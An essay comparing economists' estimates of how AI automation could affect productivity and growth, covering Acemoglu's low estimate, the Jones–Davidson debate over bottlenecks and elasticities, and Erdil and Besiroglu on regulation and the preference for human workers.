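Earlier research suggested that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, and that firms would find it worth using for about 23% of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of tasks. In experiments, AI cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. The gain is then

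4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

The result is low mainly because it counts gains from only a small share of tasks. If firms used AI for every task in the original 20%, the same savings would raise productivity by 2.9% over the decade. In a reply to Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel read the evidence differently and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate.

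The experiments tested AI models from 2023 or earlier, which could do far less than those of 2026. The calculation also leaves out any effect of AI on research. It is an estimate of what early AI tools would add within ten years, so it does not conflict with Binder's estimate for an economy in which machines do everything.

### Benjamin Jones and Davidson

In his review, Benjamin Jones considers explosive growth of 30% a year very unlikely, and he doubts Davidson's argument that an earlier tenfold acceleration makes another one plausible. His main reason is bottlenecks. He recalls calculating that if AI did half of all tasks with infinite productivity, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson replied that a standard elasticity of two thirds gives a fourfold rise. Both calculations are correct, but Jones's result implies an elasticity of about 0.37. They disagree about the elasticity,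 which sets the column to use in the table of ceilings.

Jones also argues that more machines will not always mean more of what people want. Self-driving cars could replace every driver, but doubling the number of cars would not get anyone across town faster, and might cause traffic jams. Faster travel would need new inventions. Machines might speed up invention, but some experiments take years, and testing an AI system's theories might require a bigger particle collider, which people or machines would first have to build.

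Davidson answered that average income could rise a hundredfold without any new products if everyone consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year. Jones objected that corruption, conflict and weak property rights have kept most countries from adopting existing technology, and he saw no argument that AI would solve those problems. Davidson thought a shortage of skills explained part of the gap, since skilled people who move to poor countries usually still earn high salaries there.

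Davidson and Jones were closer by the end of the exchange than at the start. Davidson accepted that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth if AI could provide only services that need no new infrastructure. Jones said that 30% annual growth seemed more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade. Growth at that rate for a century would multiply income by about 250 billion.

### Regulation and the preference for people

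Some tasks might stay human because the law requires it. Owners of old equipment and workers with threatened skills have good reason to resist change, and Jones expects doctors, lawyers and public sector unions to do so. *Explosive growth from AI automation* says governments could slow AI down by restricting the largest training runs (the computations that create new AI models), forbidding companies to train AI on copyrighted data, or requiring human supervision in hospitals and courtrooms. In the equations, a task that legally requires a human has the same effect as one that no machine can do.

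Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless consider regulation unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Restrictions would have to last for decades across most of the world, while AI became cheaper to train and the countries that allowed it became richer and militarily stronger. Davidson similarly argues that a single region that allowed full automation would eventually dominate world output. Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain's attempts between the 1780s and 1840s to stop skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, though smugglers got both out. But Britain was trying to keep the machines for itself, so the episode is weak evidence of what happens when governments want to limit a technology at home. Nuclear power fits their argument less well, because strict rules did slow its growth in many countries at once. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI would be harder to hold back because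 it is worth far more.

People might also prefer other people for some work, such as teaching or therapy. Computers have played chess better than any human for decades, yet audiences still pay to watch human champions. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would prefer humans for 5% to 10% of today's tasks. With an elasticity of 0.7, output could still rise at least a thousandfold. Even if the share were 25% and the elasticity one third, output could rise eightfold, which would count as explosive growth if it happened within about eight years. All these figures assume that displaced workers move freely into the jobs that remain, so that former truck drivers, for example, could become therapists and find enough clients.

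The speed of automation matters as much as its extent. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a ten-thousandfold rise in output would not be explosive if it took 80 years, because growth would average only about 12% a year. Over 35 years, it would average 30%. They doubt that full automation would take longer than 30 or 40 years once AI began to affect growth noticeably. They also note that steady automation produces uneven growth, with most of the gain coming at the end, because each remaining task holds back more of the economy than the one before. They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most or all human work.

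### What the dispute is about

The two sides' forecasts differ more than their assumptions, and both use the same equation for combining tasks. Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth once machines can do everything, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that a few essential human tasks would eventually limit output. They disagree about whether and when machines will take over the last tasks, and about how well the economy could do without the people who perform them.

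Which tasks still need people matters for Binder's estimates, because his growth rates describe industries that supply one another with steel, machines and electricity. Musicians and therapists supply none of these. If personal services like theirs were the only work that still needed people, the cost of those services would rise and GDP growth would slow, but factories could keep doubling. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly point out that energy use, chip production or military strength could grow explosively even if GDP did not.

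If building and running factories needed people for even a twentieth of the work, the limit would apply to physical output too. Once human work became the bottleneck, industry would add roughly the same number of machines each year instead of a growing number. Human work would limit growth in the same way that outside parts limit a self-copying factory with 95% closure when its suppliers cannot expand.
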